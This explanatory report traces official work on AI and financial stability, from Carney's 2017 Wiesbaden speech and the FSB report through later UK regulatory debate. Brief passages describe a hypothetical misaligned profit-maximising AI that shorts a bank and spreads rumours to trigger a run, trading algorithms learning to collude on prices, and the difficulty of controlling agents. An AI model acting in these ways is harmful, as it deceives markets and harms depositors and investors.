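# AI in finance under Mark Carney: the 2017 Financial Stability Board report and the 2019 Bank of England survey

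## Carney's two posts and the January 2017 speech on financial technology

Mark Carney, a Canadian central banker who later became Canada's prime minister, led the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Bank of England when they published early official studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance. In November 2017 the FSB, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, issued a report on how AI could affect financial stability, meaning the financial system's ability to keep providing payments, credit and insurance when a shock hits. In October 2019 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of machine learning in UK financial firms. Staff and expert groups prepared both documents. Carney gave his own views in speeches, including one in Wiesbaden, Germany, in January 2017. The speeches and the two documents describe how algorithms might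 destabilise markets and how far firms had adopted them. Some of the warnings can now be tested against later events.

### The institutions and their powers

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 countries and four other financial centres, along with international standard-setters. It is not based on a treaty, and its policies are not legally binding, as the Financial Stability Board's *Work of the FSB* explains. Members agree on minimum standards and commit to implementing them at home, and the FSB reports regularly to the G20. A warning from its chair can influence regulators without obliging them to act.

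The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has legal powers over financial firms. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety and soundness of individual banks and insurers, which number about 1,300 according to the Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* The PRA writes policies for these firms and tests how they would cope with stress. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the UK financial system as a whole. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*, the FPC can give binding directions to the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, for example on how much capital banks must hold against unexpected losses. It can also make recommendations to the two regulators, which must publicly explain why if they don't follow them.

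The FCA is a separate body that regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. *The FCA's general duties* (2018), a section of the UK's financial services legislation, gives it the task of making markets function well and the operational objectives of consumer protection, market integrity and competition. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *About the FCA*, it makes rules, decides which firms may operate and can bring criminal prosecutions. If a bank's trading program went wrong, the PRA would examine whether the losses threatened the bank, the FCA whether clients or the market had suffered, and the FPC whether the same fault could spread.

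Carney became chair of the FSB on 4 November 2011, while still governor of the Bank of Canada, and began a second three-year term in November 2014. FSB rules allow only one renewal, so he was due to leave on 4 November 2017. That October the members asked him to stay until 1 December 2018, as the Financial Stability Board (2017) announced, and Randal Quarles of the US Federal Reserve took over the next day. Carney was Governor of the Bank of England from 1 July 2013 to 15 March 2020, according to the Bank's *Mark Carney*. As Governor he chaired the FPC and the PRA's board, then the committee that replaced that board in March 2017. The FCA's chief executive, Andrew Bailey, sat on that committee and later succeeded Carney as Governor. So Carney held both posts when the FSB published its AI report, but only the governorship when the survey of UK firms came out.

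### Algorithms, herding and pro-cyclical behaviour

An algorithm is a set of steps for a computer to follow, and in the simplest case a person writes them. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. US regulators traced it to one trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts by algorithm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would offer 900 in the next. If volume doubled, it would offer twice as many, even while prices were collapsing.

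Machine learning is a branch of AI in which a program derives its own rules from data. A lender might give a program the records of 100,000 past loans, with each borrower's income, spending and repayments. The program searches for the combination of facts that best predicts default and uses it to score new applicants. The scoring rule may change when the lender adds newer loans, and the lender may struggle to explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

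Either kind of program can produce herding, which means many market participants taking the same action at the same time. If fifty funds own the same share and each has a program that sells after a 5% fall, a fall of that size makes all fifty sell, though none has copied another. Behaviour is pro-cyclical when it amplifies a rise or fall already under way in the market or economy. The fifty funds' sales are pro-cyclical because they push the price lower and may set off sales by other funds whose trigger is 7%. A lender is also pro-cyclical if it relaxes its standards while house prices rise, feeding the boom, and cuts credit when they fall.

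### The speech at Wiesbaden

Carney gave the speech *The Promise of FinTech* on 25 January 2017, as chair of the FSB, at a conference organised by Germany's central bank. Germany held the G20 presidency and had asked the FSB to examine how financial technology (fintech) might affect financial stability. Carney mentioned machine learning only twice, once in a list of enabling technologies, alongside mobile phones and cryptography, and once as something central banks were trying out themselves. His warnings were about algorithms in general, and apply equally to hand-written and learned rules.

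He organised the speech around the chain of services that a large bank provides, starting from his own student job as a bank teller in Canada. A teller got to know the customers, and the bank could lend and sell to them more sensibly as a result. Technology firms were now collecting the same knowledge as payments data. Carney's slides paired each link of the chain with new technologies and a risk to stability:

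| Link in the chain | New technology | Risk to stability |
|---|---|---|
| Payment services | Digital wallets, electronic money | New concentrations, single points of failure |
| Customer relationship | Comparison and switching tools, robo-advisers (programs that give investment advice) | More volatile deposits, liquidity risk |
| Retail and commercial banking | Peer-to-peer lending, big data analytics | Future business models, pro-cyclicality |
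| Wholesale banking and markets | High-frequency trading, other algorithms | Excess volatility, impaired markets |
| Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Distributed ledgers (shared transaction records) | Critical suppliers, operational and cyber risk |

Carney said in the speech that high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell at very high speed, had grown from a small base in the early 2000s to account for up to three-quarters of equity trading volumes and around 40% of foreign exchange. He called these figures estimates and named no source. The footnote attached to them discusses a 2001 cut in the minimum price step on the New York Stock Exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* puts the share at roughly 55% of US equity volume and about 40% in Europe, so three-quarters looks like the top of the range. The difference matters little, since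 the argument requires only that algorithms do a large part of the trading.

The speech's subtitle, "Something New Under the Sun?", alludes to Ecclesiastes, and Carney's starting point for regulators was that there was nothing new. Activities that create the same stability risks should be regulated consistently, whichever institution carries them out. Regulators need not bring a firm inside the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what they supervise, just because it is outside. For credit, the principle meant regulating familiar dangers in the same way whatever "credit algorithm" a lender used. New software did not exempt a start-up from banking rules or justify extra ones. The principle is less help with a risk that has no older equivalent. Carney left some room for such risks by asking which fintech activities might become systemic because they provided new critical functions.

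### From algorithm to instability

Carney had the most data on lending. Peer-to-peer platforms, which match savers with borrowers, accounted for about 14% of new lending to small and medium-sized UK businesses, and survey evidence suggested that banks had refused credit to more than half of the platforms' business borrowers. In China, e-commerce platforms were using borrowers' transactions and searches to score them. One company, Ant Financial, had made more than 400 billion yuan of small loans, with reported default rates below 2%.

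The danger was that borrowers would come to depend on the platforms for credit and then lose it in a recession, when businesses most need it, because the scoring had been too generous or the investors behind the loans had lost confidence. Carney neither offered nor claimed to have evidence that this would happen. He said that no downturn had yet tested the platforms' lending standards or their investors' tolerance for losses, and he judged the sector still too small to threaten the financial system. He was more concerned that platforms could keep growing only by becoming more like banks, for instance by funding long loans with money that savers can withdraw early, or by making loans to sell on, as lenders did before the 2008 crisis. If that happened, he expected regulators to step in, which under his own principle would mean treating bank-like risks as they do in banks.

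Robo-advice and the algorithms that firms use to manage risk could do harm through herding. When prices fall, many programs respond by selling, and their sales push prices down further. Carney thought this most likely if the algorithms were "overly sensitive to price movements or highly correlated". Highly correlated programs could do harm even if each was sensible for its own user.

He gave no example of robo-advisers herding, and this part of the speech is conjecture. Price-sensitive trading rules can amplify a fall, however. On 7 October 2016 the pound fell by around 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly regained most of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements' *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), published twelve days before the Wiesbaden speech, lists stop-loss orders among the causes. These are simple standing instructions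 to sell once a price drops to a set level. In the crash of 2010, the damaging program ignored the price altogether, so an algorithm can also amplify a fall without being sensitive to price.

Carney also worried about automated trading's effect on liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Algorithmic traders had become an important source of liquidity, but he said they tended to be more active when markets were calm, giving "an illusion of plentiful liquidity" that might vanish during disruption. Investors who rely on selling quickly would then find few buyers, and even modest sales would move the price a long way.

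There is decent evidence for the first half of this. Aquilina, Ysusi and colleagues, in research for the FCA, found that during sudden price moves high-frequency traders, more than others, shifted their existing orders to less favourable prices, which amplified the move. In most cases they were also slower than other firms in the study to bring liquidity back to normal. The sterling episode fits too, although Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, said in *Market Functioning*, a speech given the day before Carney's, that human and automated traders had both withdrawn. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (2018), an FCA paper, found that dealers, including investment banks, had pulled back as well. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017), in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, found that the volume of sell orders could explain the first part of the fall but not the rest, and suggested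 that a pause in trading on a futures exchange might have made it worse.

Other evidence favours electronic trading. After the Brexit referendum in June 2016 the pound fell by 11% over two trading days, more than in the flash event, but the same highly electronic market remained orderly. Salmon attributed much of this to preparation, since dealers knew the date and had adjusted their algorithms. In *Keeping up with fast markets* (October 2017), Salmon added that high-frequency traders improve liquidity on average, at least for small trades. In the crisis of 2008–09 the Bank had to support the corporate bond market, which depended on dealers, but the question of supporting equities or foreign exchange never arose.

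There was much less evidence for the second half of Carney's claim, that vanishing liquidity could endanger the financial system. In comments published by the Bank for International Settlements, Carney himself had said that no systemically important institution suffered material losses in the sterling event and that spillovers to other markets were very limited. Salmon later described a worse case, in which a flash event could coincide with the setting of a benchmark exchange rate, or with traders having to post more collateral, and the distorted prices would then force further sales. He had no example of this happening, though he could not rule it out.

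Carney proposed no specific remedy for robo-advice or automated trading at Wiesbaden. He said that conduct regulators such as the FCA were already dealing with whether advice suited the client, which is a different problem from herding. More generally, he said that as risks emerged, authorities could be expected to watch the regulatory perimeter more closely, adjust banks' safety requirements more often, strengthen the arrangements for handling failing banks, manage operational and cyber risks with more discipline, and assess the effects of new technology on markets. He had been more concrete about the sterling event, saying that firms needed adequate governance, systems and controls, and should consider how their trading might affect the market.

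Carney also warned, in a single sentence, that banks might come to rely on the same hosts for online banking or the same cloud computing companies, so that one supplier's failure would hit many of them at once. Regulators call this third-party dependency. Carney cited no case of it, but the FSB's experts discussed the problem again that November in relation to AI suppliers.

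## The Financial Stability Board's report of November 2017

The Financial Stability Board published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) on 1 November, nine months after the Wiesbaden speech. Experts from the FSB's Financial Innovation Network drafted the report, and its warnings are theirs rather than Carney's. The accompanying press release (Financial Stability Board, 2017) does not quote him.

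The experts had limited evidence, as data on adoption were largely unavailable. They held workshops in San Francisco in April and in Basel in June with representatives of seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology companies and two industry bodies, and spoke to other firms separately. Half of those eighteen organisations were technology companies, which could explain what AI does but not how many banks use it. The experts called their work a horizon-scanning piece and qualified almost every risk with "could" or "may".

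### Uses and expected benefits

The experts sorted the uses of AI into four groups:

- serving customers, for instance by scoring borrowers, pricing insurance and answering questions through chatbots;
- running the firm, which includes making the most of scarce capital, checking other models and estimating how far a large trade will move the price;
- trading and managing portfolios;
- complying with regulation and, on the authorities' side, enforcing it.

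Some of the most concrete examples came from the authorities. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had trained a program on the results of past inspections. It was five times better than chance at finding language in investment managers' filings that merited referral to enforcement. The Bank of Italy was using the mood of Twitter posts as a rough measure of depositors' trust in banks.

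The expected benefits were mostly gains in efficiency. Lenders could judge credit risk faster and more cheaply, firms could catch more fraud, and supervisors could spot trouble sooner. Traders who processed information better would correct mispriced assets before the errors grew large. The experts also thought AI might make markets more diverse, if robo-advisers tailored portfolios to each client and hedge funds found strategies unlike anyone else's. That diversity depends on firms using different programs, and the experts' main worry about trading was that the programs might be too similar.

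### Similar models and the "single node"

If traders who used machine learning earned more than those who didn't, rivals would adopt similar methods, and a growing share of the market's money would follow the same signals. When the signals changed, these traders would herd. The experts wrote that there was "no evidence of this occurring to date". Another FSB group had likewise found no evidence that robo-advisers' algorithms or portfolios were converging, the danger that Carney had raised at Wiesbaden. The experts also noted that a strategy earns less as more traders use it, which discourages crowding. But traders learn this from falling profits, after many have already adopted the strategy.

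Firms can also move together without imitating anybody. The experts warned that if many firms depend on the same data and algorithms, a fault in the data could hit them all "as if it were a single node", even if they are thousands of legally separate institutions. A new strategy designed to exploit the common algorithm could do the same. This is a problem for supervisors who examine banks one at a time, because each bank may look prudent on its own.

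In a hypothetical example, 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling £10m of shares on a given day. In one market the funds' models are independent, while in the other all the funds use the same model and so make the same decision.

| | Independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales per day | £50m | £50m |
| Standard deviation | about £22m | about £218m |
| Chance that nobody sells | 0.6% | 95% |
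| Chance that sales exceed £100m | about 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all £1bn is sold at once | practically zero | 5% |

Average sales are the same, but the standard deviation, which measures how far sales typically stray from the average, is ten times as large with a shared model. Even a correlation of only 0.1 between any two funds' decisions raises the standard deviation to about £72m. The shared-model market is also quieter on most days. Someone who watched it for ten days would more likely than not see no sales at all, and might conclude that it was the safer market. Real markets have buyers who step in when prices fall, and funds with different holdings, both of which would lessen the impact.

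### Switches, suppliers and opaque models

A trader who can't tell why a program is behaving oddly may turn it off by hand with a kill switch. That is sensible for one firm, but if many firms do it together, the market loses buyers and sellers. The experts thought that firms might then wait for one another before switching back on, and that this added to the need for circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. The sterling flash event of 2016, when human and automated traders pulled back together, makes this plausible, though it is evidence about withdrawal in general rather than about AI.

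The report was more specific than Carney had been about dependency on third parties. AI development already relied on a fairly small number of outside companies. Large suppliers have advantages of reputation and scale, and their products work together, so the market could tend towards monopoly. Many suppliers might also be outside the regulatory perimeter, so supervisors could question a bank but not the company whose program it runs. Several regulators held that final responsibility always rests with the regulated firm. That gives each bank good reason to vet its supplier, but does little to reduce the risk of all the banks depending on the same one.

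Explainability, which the report calls "interpretability", is how far a person can understand why a model gave a particular output. The experts judged many machine-learning models difficult or impossible to interpret, and suspected that firms would overlook this as long as the results were good. Firms and supervisors would then struggle to predict how the models would affect markets, especially when several models interacted. Many of the models had also been trained on data from a period of low volatility. Machine learning finds correlations rather than causes, so a model trained only on data from calm markets cannot be relied on to work well in a crisis. Stress tests, in which a bank estimates what it would lose in an imagined crisis, could be unreliable for the same reason if their models were trained on too little data from real crises.

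The last mechanism is that AI could lead firms to take more risk. Banks keep liquidity buffers, meaning cash and assets they can sell quickly, in case of sudden withdrawals. AI can search for the cheapest way to satisfy the rules, and the experts warned that if firms optimised without paying due attention to risks, the result might be smaller buffers, more borrowing and more long-term lending on short-term funds. Each makes a firm more fragile, even if it breaks no rules. For example, a fund that buys £100m of shares with £20m of its own money and borrows the rest loses all its own money if the shares fall 20%. If it puts in only £10m, a 10% fall is enough. The warning is plausible because the experts thought capital optimisation was one of the uses of AI that was growing rapidly.

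### What the experts asked for

The experts listed many dangers but made modest requests. They wanted authorities to keep monitoring the use of AI and to update the assessment later. They said firms should test their tools properly, train them on unbiased data and make them auditable, so that an outsider could check how the tools reached a decision. Firms should also have people with the right skills in risk management, internal audit and the teams that run the models, though supervisors might lack those skills too.

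The experts proposed no new rules. They knew of no international standards specific to AI, but they pointed to existing guidance on algorithmic trading and to European rules, due in early 2018, that would require firms to develop trading algorithms carefully. They also suggested that regulators might need to revise some practices to let firms benefit fully from AI.

The report's choice of monitoring over new rules was defensible given how little anyone knew. A rule against firms using overly similar models, for example, would have required a way to measure similarity, which nobody had. The weak point was that the report set no timetable for the monitoring.

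### Later FSB reports

The FSB returned to the subject seven years later, after the spread of large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can write and answer questions. *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyber attacks, and poor models, data or governance. All but cyber attacks had been central to the 2017 report. The 2024 report repeats almost unchanged the warnings about institutions acting in unison and about firms using kill switches at the same time, again without citing an actual case.

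Large language models now gave a concrete reason to expect firms to use similar models. Few banks can afford to train one, so most adapt a model that a technology company has already trained. Most of these models have the same basic design, and many were trained partly on the same collections of web pages. Developers often keep their training data secret, so a bank's model may share sources with a competitor's without the bank knowing. The FSB expected little effect on markets if firms mainly use the models to draft documents and look things up, but a potentially large one if they use them to design investment strategies.

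By 2025 the FSB had also found that financial authorities did little monitoring of AI. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports on a survey of FSB members, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected any data on correlated markets. They had no direct measure of how firms' models interact, and there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes.

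The experts' 2017 remark still held eight years later. That isn't very reassuring, because hardly anyone had been looking, and in the illustration above a market with a shared model looks normal on most days.

The warning about suppliers has the best support. In the surveys of UK firms, the three most-used suppliers of AI models made up 44% of the suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Switzerland's financial supervisor found that more than 90% of the AI users it surveyed used chatbots from AI companies. Problems at one supplier may also affect markets. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper in which Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

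The concentration that the experts had expected in 2017 has arrived, but it does not amount to a systemic failure. Firms seemed to make limited use of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in their critical operations. Some could reduce their dependence on suppliers by running downloadable models on their own machines. The FSB found that authorities had made more progress in monitoring suppliers than in monitoring other AI risks, often because they already had rules for outsourcing. Few, however, assessed how easily a bank could replace a supplier.

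### Experiments with AI traders

Because real markets offer so little data on whether AI herds, researchers have turned to laboratory experiments. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve paper, put large language models through classic experiments on herding among investors. In these experiments, each participant gets a private clue to an asset's value, sees what others have done, and must decide whether to rely on the clue or follow the others.

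*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports how AI models performed in an experiment first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. Cascades, in which participants disregard their own information and follow the crowd, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the humans'.

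That is decent evidence that language models herd less than people do. But Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd, where herding was the best choice, by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit, and a trading firm would presumably give its models the same guidance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has yet tested whether herding increases when markets are under stress, when it would do the most damage.

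The results also bear only indirectly on the danger of a shared model, because participants in such an experiment have clues of their own. Funds that run the same model on the same data would in effect all have the same clue, and following it would lead them all to make the same trade, even if they rarely imitated one another.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) is more directly relevant. The researchers had language models trade in an experimental market that has often produced bubbles and crashes when people take part. Some markets contained copies of one model and others a mixture of models. Prices typically settled near the asset's fundamental value, and most models forecast prices better than human traders. But the models finished with more similar portfolio values than people do, which the researchers took as a sign of less variety in strategy. These results give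 some support to both the hopes and the fears of 2017.

Other work casts doubt on how rational AI traders are. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) simulated a market in which every trader was an AI, and the traders showed pronounced human-like tendencies. However, their portfolios were more strongly linked to their price expectations than those of human investors, for whom the link is weak, partly because of inertia and inattention. Inertia probably steadies real markets a little, since not everyone acts on a mistaken belief at once. Traders without it might sell more quickly because of a shared error.

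The 2017 report also covered collusion between trading programs, but only in a few lines. It considered what would happen if programs learned to behave in ways that would count as collusion between people, and noted that intent might be difficult to prove. By 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could cite research in which algorithms learned to charge higher prices without communicating. Its sources include a study of German petrol prices and a paper by Winston Dou and colleagues on AI-powered trading. The possibility is therefore real, and the 2017 report gave it too little weight, but the FSB reported no case from a live financial market.

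### Cyber attacks and AI shares

The largest gap in the 2017 report is probably cyber risk. The experts expected AI to help firms detect attacks, and warned that criminals might manipulate prices by exploiting predictable trading programs, but they did not discuss attackers who use AI to break into banks. The 2024 report covers this at length, along with fraud using faked voices and videos. It also covers disinformation, such as a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, that appeared to move US share prices briefly in May 2023. Another scenario in the report, purely hypothetical, involves a misaligned system, one that does not work as intended or within the law. Told to maximise profit, it might bet against a bank's shares and then spread rumours to start a run on the bank.

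In 2026 Andrew Bailey, by then chair of the FSB as well as Governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting of 31 August. He called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system, Seers reported for Reuters, because it could change the speed, scale and economics of an attack. Bailey also warned that dependence on a few technology companies could undermine confidence across the system. The dependence on suppliers that the FSB raised in 2017 had become part of the cyber risk, since a successful attack on one shared supplier could reach many banks.

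Bailey asked for more than the experts did. According to the Financial Stability Board, he called on governments to support the safe and responsible release of the most advanced models, and on financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. He said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of such models. Bank supervisors can't fill that gap alone, because they don't supervise most of the companies that make decisions about releasing models.

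The letter also describes a danger that comes from people's optimism about AI companies rather than from how banks use AI. Investors had been borrowing more to buy shares while AI-related investments looked expensive, and Bailey thought the combination could amplify a fall in the market. The experts in 2017 had feared a different kind of leverage, which would have come from programs trimming a firm's safety margins. They had mentioned the growing investment in AI only as a benefit, under the heading of economic growth.

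## Carney's speeches of 2018 and 2019 and the Bank's approach to AI

On 23 October 2018, nearly a year after the FSB's report, Carney set out where he thought AI suited finance and where it didn't in *AI and the Global Economy*, a set of slides for a machine-learning conference at the University of Toronto. In June 2019 he said that the Bank of England was open to wider use of AI, and looked to the boards of financial firms to deal with bias and unfamiliar situations. The Bank still relies mainly on existing rules and accountable managers. A committee of MPs has criticised this as too passive, and in 2026 Bank officials began to discuss new controls on AI agents, programs that can act on their own to achieve a goal.

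### The Toronto slides

Carney used a diagram from three Toronto economists, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, that separates prediction from judgement. A program trained on past loans might predict that a borrower has a 4% chance of defaulting. Someone must still judge whether that risk is acceptable at the interest rate on offer. The lender then acts, and the outcome becomes feedback for the next prediction.

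Carney thought AI does well mostly where prediction is easy because the question is clear, the future should resemble the past, and data is plentiful. Examples include underwriting insurance and detecting fraud and money laundering. AI also suits markets whose set rules reward speed and consistency. For instance, when a share joins an index, funds that track the index must buy it, and a program can trade around that predictable demand. In credit and compliance, AI can supply a first prediction or a second opinion for a person to weigh. It can also overcome human biases such as loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

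Fraud is a slightly awkward example, because fraudsters change their methods once banks catch on. But fixed rules may be worse than machine learning. Proudman (2019), the Bank's head of bank supervision, said in the speech *Managing Machines* that false alarms commonly made up 85% or more of the alerts from money-laundering checks. Most firms had used fixed rules for these checks, and those that switched to machine learning were finding more cases with fewer false alerts.

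The FSB's experts had already described many of these uses, so the new element was the attempt to say what they have in common. Carney's list of difficulties was closer to the FSB report:

| Where AI struggles, according to Carney | Closest point in the FSB report of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Structural shifts and long-term influences on value, such as demographics, climate change and AI itself | Largely new; the experts had warned about models trained only in calm markets |
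| Too little data | Partly repeated; the experts had applied this to stress tests |
| Black-box algorithms that are hard to audit or interpret | Repeated |
| Dependence on third parties, with single points of failure outside the regulatory perimeter | Repeated |
| Biased data and closer interconnections, which could lead to pro-cyclical behaviour | Mostly repeated, with more emphasis on bias |
| Trade-offs involving innovation, competition, performance and privacy | Not among the report's main stability risks |

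The first difficulty is a shortage of relevant data. A model trained on thirty years of mortgages has data on rising and falling house prices, but none on insurers withdrawing from a whole coastline because of flooding. More data from the same thirty years would not help. Carney linked this shortage to "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, which means uncertainty to which nobody can attach reliable odds. A model will usually produce a number anyway, which a bank might wrongly treat like any other forecast.

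Carney also reported that 90% of trading in futures, 80% in US equities and 65% in spot foreign exchange was electronic, and that all three markets had automated trading that included AI. Around 60% of trading in European government bonds was electronic too, but little of it was automated. Carney had hardly mentioned machine learning at Wiesbaden 21 months earlier, but he now treated it as already present in some of the world's largest markets. The slides do not show how much of the trading used it or whether it had made those markets less stable.

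### The Mansion House speech

Carney (2019) gave the speech *Enable, Empower, Ensure* to bankers and merchants at the Mansion House in London on 20 June. Much of it was about payments and climate change. He was encouraging about technology, saying the Bank was "open to greater adoption" of cloud computing and AI if firms did so safely and in ways that made the system more resilient. Major banks already ran a quarter of their activities on the cloud, and he cited a consultancy's estimate that using it at scale could cut unit costs by 30–50%.

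Carney saw a specific benefit for small and medium-sized businesses in the UK, which were short of about £22bn in funding. Banks had rejected two-fifths of those that applied for loans. Many had valuable brands or customer lists but no buildings to offer as security. One lender, Iwoca, had used trading data such as sales and customer reviews to lend more than £900m to over 25,000 small businesses in five years. Carney thought such schemes were still too small to close the funding gap. Unlike at Wiesbaden, he did not dwell on what would happen to this lending in a recession.

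Carney named two sets of risks. The first came from cloud computing, where two companies earned nearly half of all revenue, so a cyber attack on one of them could disrupt many banks at once. The second arose when data or algorithms were biased, or when a situation was unlike past experience, which made prediction difficult and judgement more important. He said those cases required "robust governance at board level". This follows from the Toronto diagram, since the board is responsible for the judgement that the model can't supply.

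Boards are a reasonable remedy for bias, because directors can ask why a lending model rejects so many applicants from one district and have it withdrawn if nobody has a good answer. They can do much less about concentration, since no single board can stop other banks from choosing the same cloud company. Carney promised a statement from the PRA that autumn on how it would supervise firms' use of the cloud. He also promised a forum with the FCA to discuss the survey of firms and work out a supervisory approach to AI.

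Carney was much stricter about Libra, a digital currency that a group of technology companies had proposed that week. He said its terms of engagement had to be in place before any launch, a condition he did not set for AI. The difference makes sense if Libra was a new payment system that might become systemically important and AI was a tool inside firms the Bank already supervised. It makes less sense for AI suppliers, many of which were outside the regulatory perimeter.

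### Existing rules and accountable managers

Carney ended the speech with some old lessons. The first, which he had already set out at Wiesbaden, was that similar activities should be regulated consistently. The Bank now calls its approach technology-agnostic, meaning that a bank has the same duties whether it sets loan prices with a spreadsheet or a neural network.

The PRA had already applied the idea to trading. Its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading took effect on 30 June 2018, according to the Bank of England's *Algorithmic trading* (2018). The statement set expectations for governance and risk controls. Firms had to approve and test algorithms before using them, and keep an inventory of those in use. These requirements applied whether a person had written the trading rule or a program had learned it. If a firm fell short after the deadline, the PRA would address this through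 ordinary supervision.

Two weeks before the Mansion House speech, Proudman explained how the approach should work for AI. He began with the example of a technology company that had trained a program on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The company discovered the flaw only from the program's results. Proudman concluded that firms must test a model both before and after they start using it, and in some cases let a person override it.

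Proudman's second concern was responsibility. If a manager tells an employee to do something unethical, the employee can refuse or report it. Proudman called this a double lock, and pointed out that a machine provides no second lock. More of the responsibility therefore falls on the board and on the technical staff who build the system. He also expected the switch to AI itself to be risky, because it changes a firm's systems, suppliers and required skills all at once. He said boards should prioritise data governance, monitor people's incentives and responsibilities, and make sure they have the skills to manage the change.

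Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives accountable for the parts of a firm they run. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent failures, and Proudman asked what that means when a model keeps learning after its approval. If a bank buys a credit model that works well for a year and then starts to reject good borrowers, the supplier may have designed it badly, or the bank may have fed it the wrong data. Proudman offered no test for deciding which had happened, and said firms would have to consider how to allocate responsibility. This leaves a gap, because the regime works by identifying the person at fault.

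### The case for the approach and the case against

There is a good argument for rules that don't mention AI. The program that sold futures in the flash crash of 2010 set its sales as a percentage of trading volume, so a rule confined to machine learning would not have covered it. Specific rules also go out of date. If the Bank had written detailed rules for the credit-scoring models of 2019, they would have been of little use for the language models that banks began to adopt a few years later, whereas a duty to test models applies to both.

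Firms also seem content with the current rules. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA asked how their rules should apply to AI, and many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely, according to a letter from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). This is good evidence that the rules do not obstruct adoption, but weaker evidence that they prevent harm, because firms have an interest in keeping rules light.

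The main objection is that duties on each firm don't ensure a stable system. The Bank's own Financial Policy Committee accepted this in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), explaining that firms may lack the information or incentive to take account of the whole system, so their collective behaviour can cause instability even if each manages its own risks well.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, examined the approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026. The MPs accused the authorities of taking a risky "wait and see" approach. They wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. Designation lets the regulators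 directly oversee a supplier's services to finance, which a bank's board cannot do.

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reported in April. They said that existing rules already covered AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. Breeden cited, among other things, principles on model risk management for banks, issued in 2023 and written partly with AI in mind. The Bank had also held discussions with banks and insurers, helped produce guidance on cyber security, and made AI a priority for supervision in 2026.

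Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. Instead, the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption to inform its wider stress tests, and working to add AI to its tests of firms' cyber defences. The regulators had published their final rules on suppliers in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies and officials were still gathering evidence.

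"Wait and see" is therefore a little unfair to the Bank, although most of what Breeden described was monitoring, discussion and guidance. The MPs' criticism was strongest on suppliers. Carney had spoken about the dependence on shared cloud companies at Wiesbaden in 2017, and nine years later the power to address it existed but had not been used.

### The Bank's view of AI agents

In its April 2025 paper the FPC identified four areas to watch:

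- banks' and insurers' use of AI in core decisions;
- its use in financial markets;
- reliance on a few AI suppliers;
- cyber attacks.

The worry about core decisions adds a slower risk to the herding that Carney described. If many lenders use models with the same weakness, they may all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply to the same kind of borrower. This can do damage without any rapid trading, and the losses may appear only years later. The Bank of England judged that the use of AI to manage credit risk was still at an early stage, though insurers already used it widely to set prices. Autonomous AI trading did not yet seem widespread, but more than half of the patents that high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms were filing related to AI.

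A year later, Breeden reported that the FPC still saw no systemic risk from firms' use of the more advanced forms of AI, but expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". The FPC asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The tone was more urgent by November, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents and to align them (make them pursue what their users intend), both individually and when several interact. As a result, the FPC considered cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat. It was also concerned that firms were becoming more closely linked by using the same technologies and suppliers.

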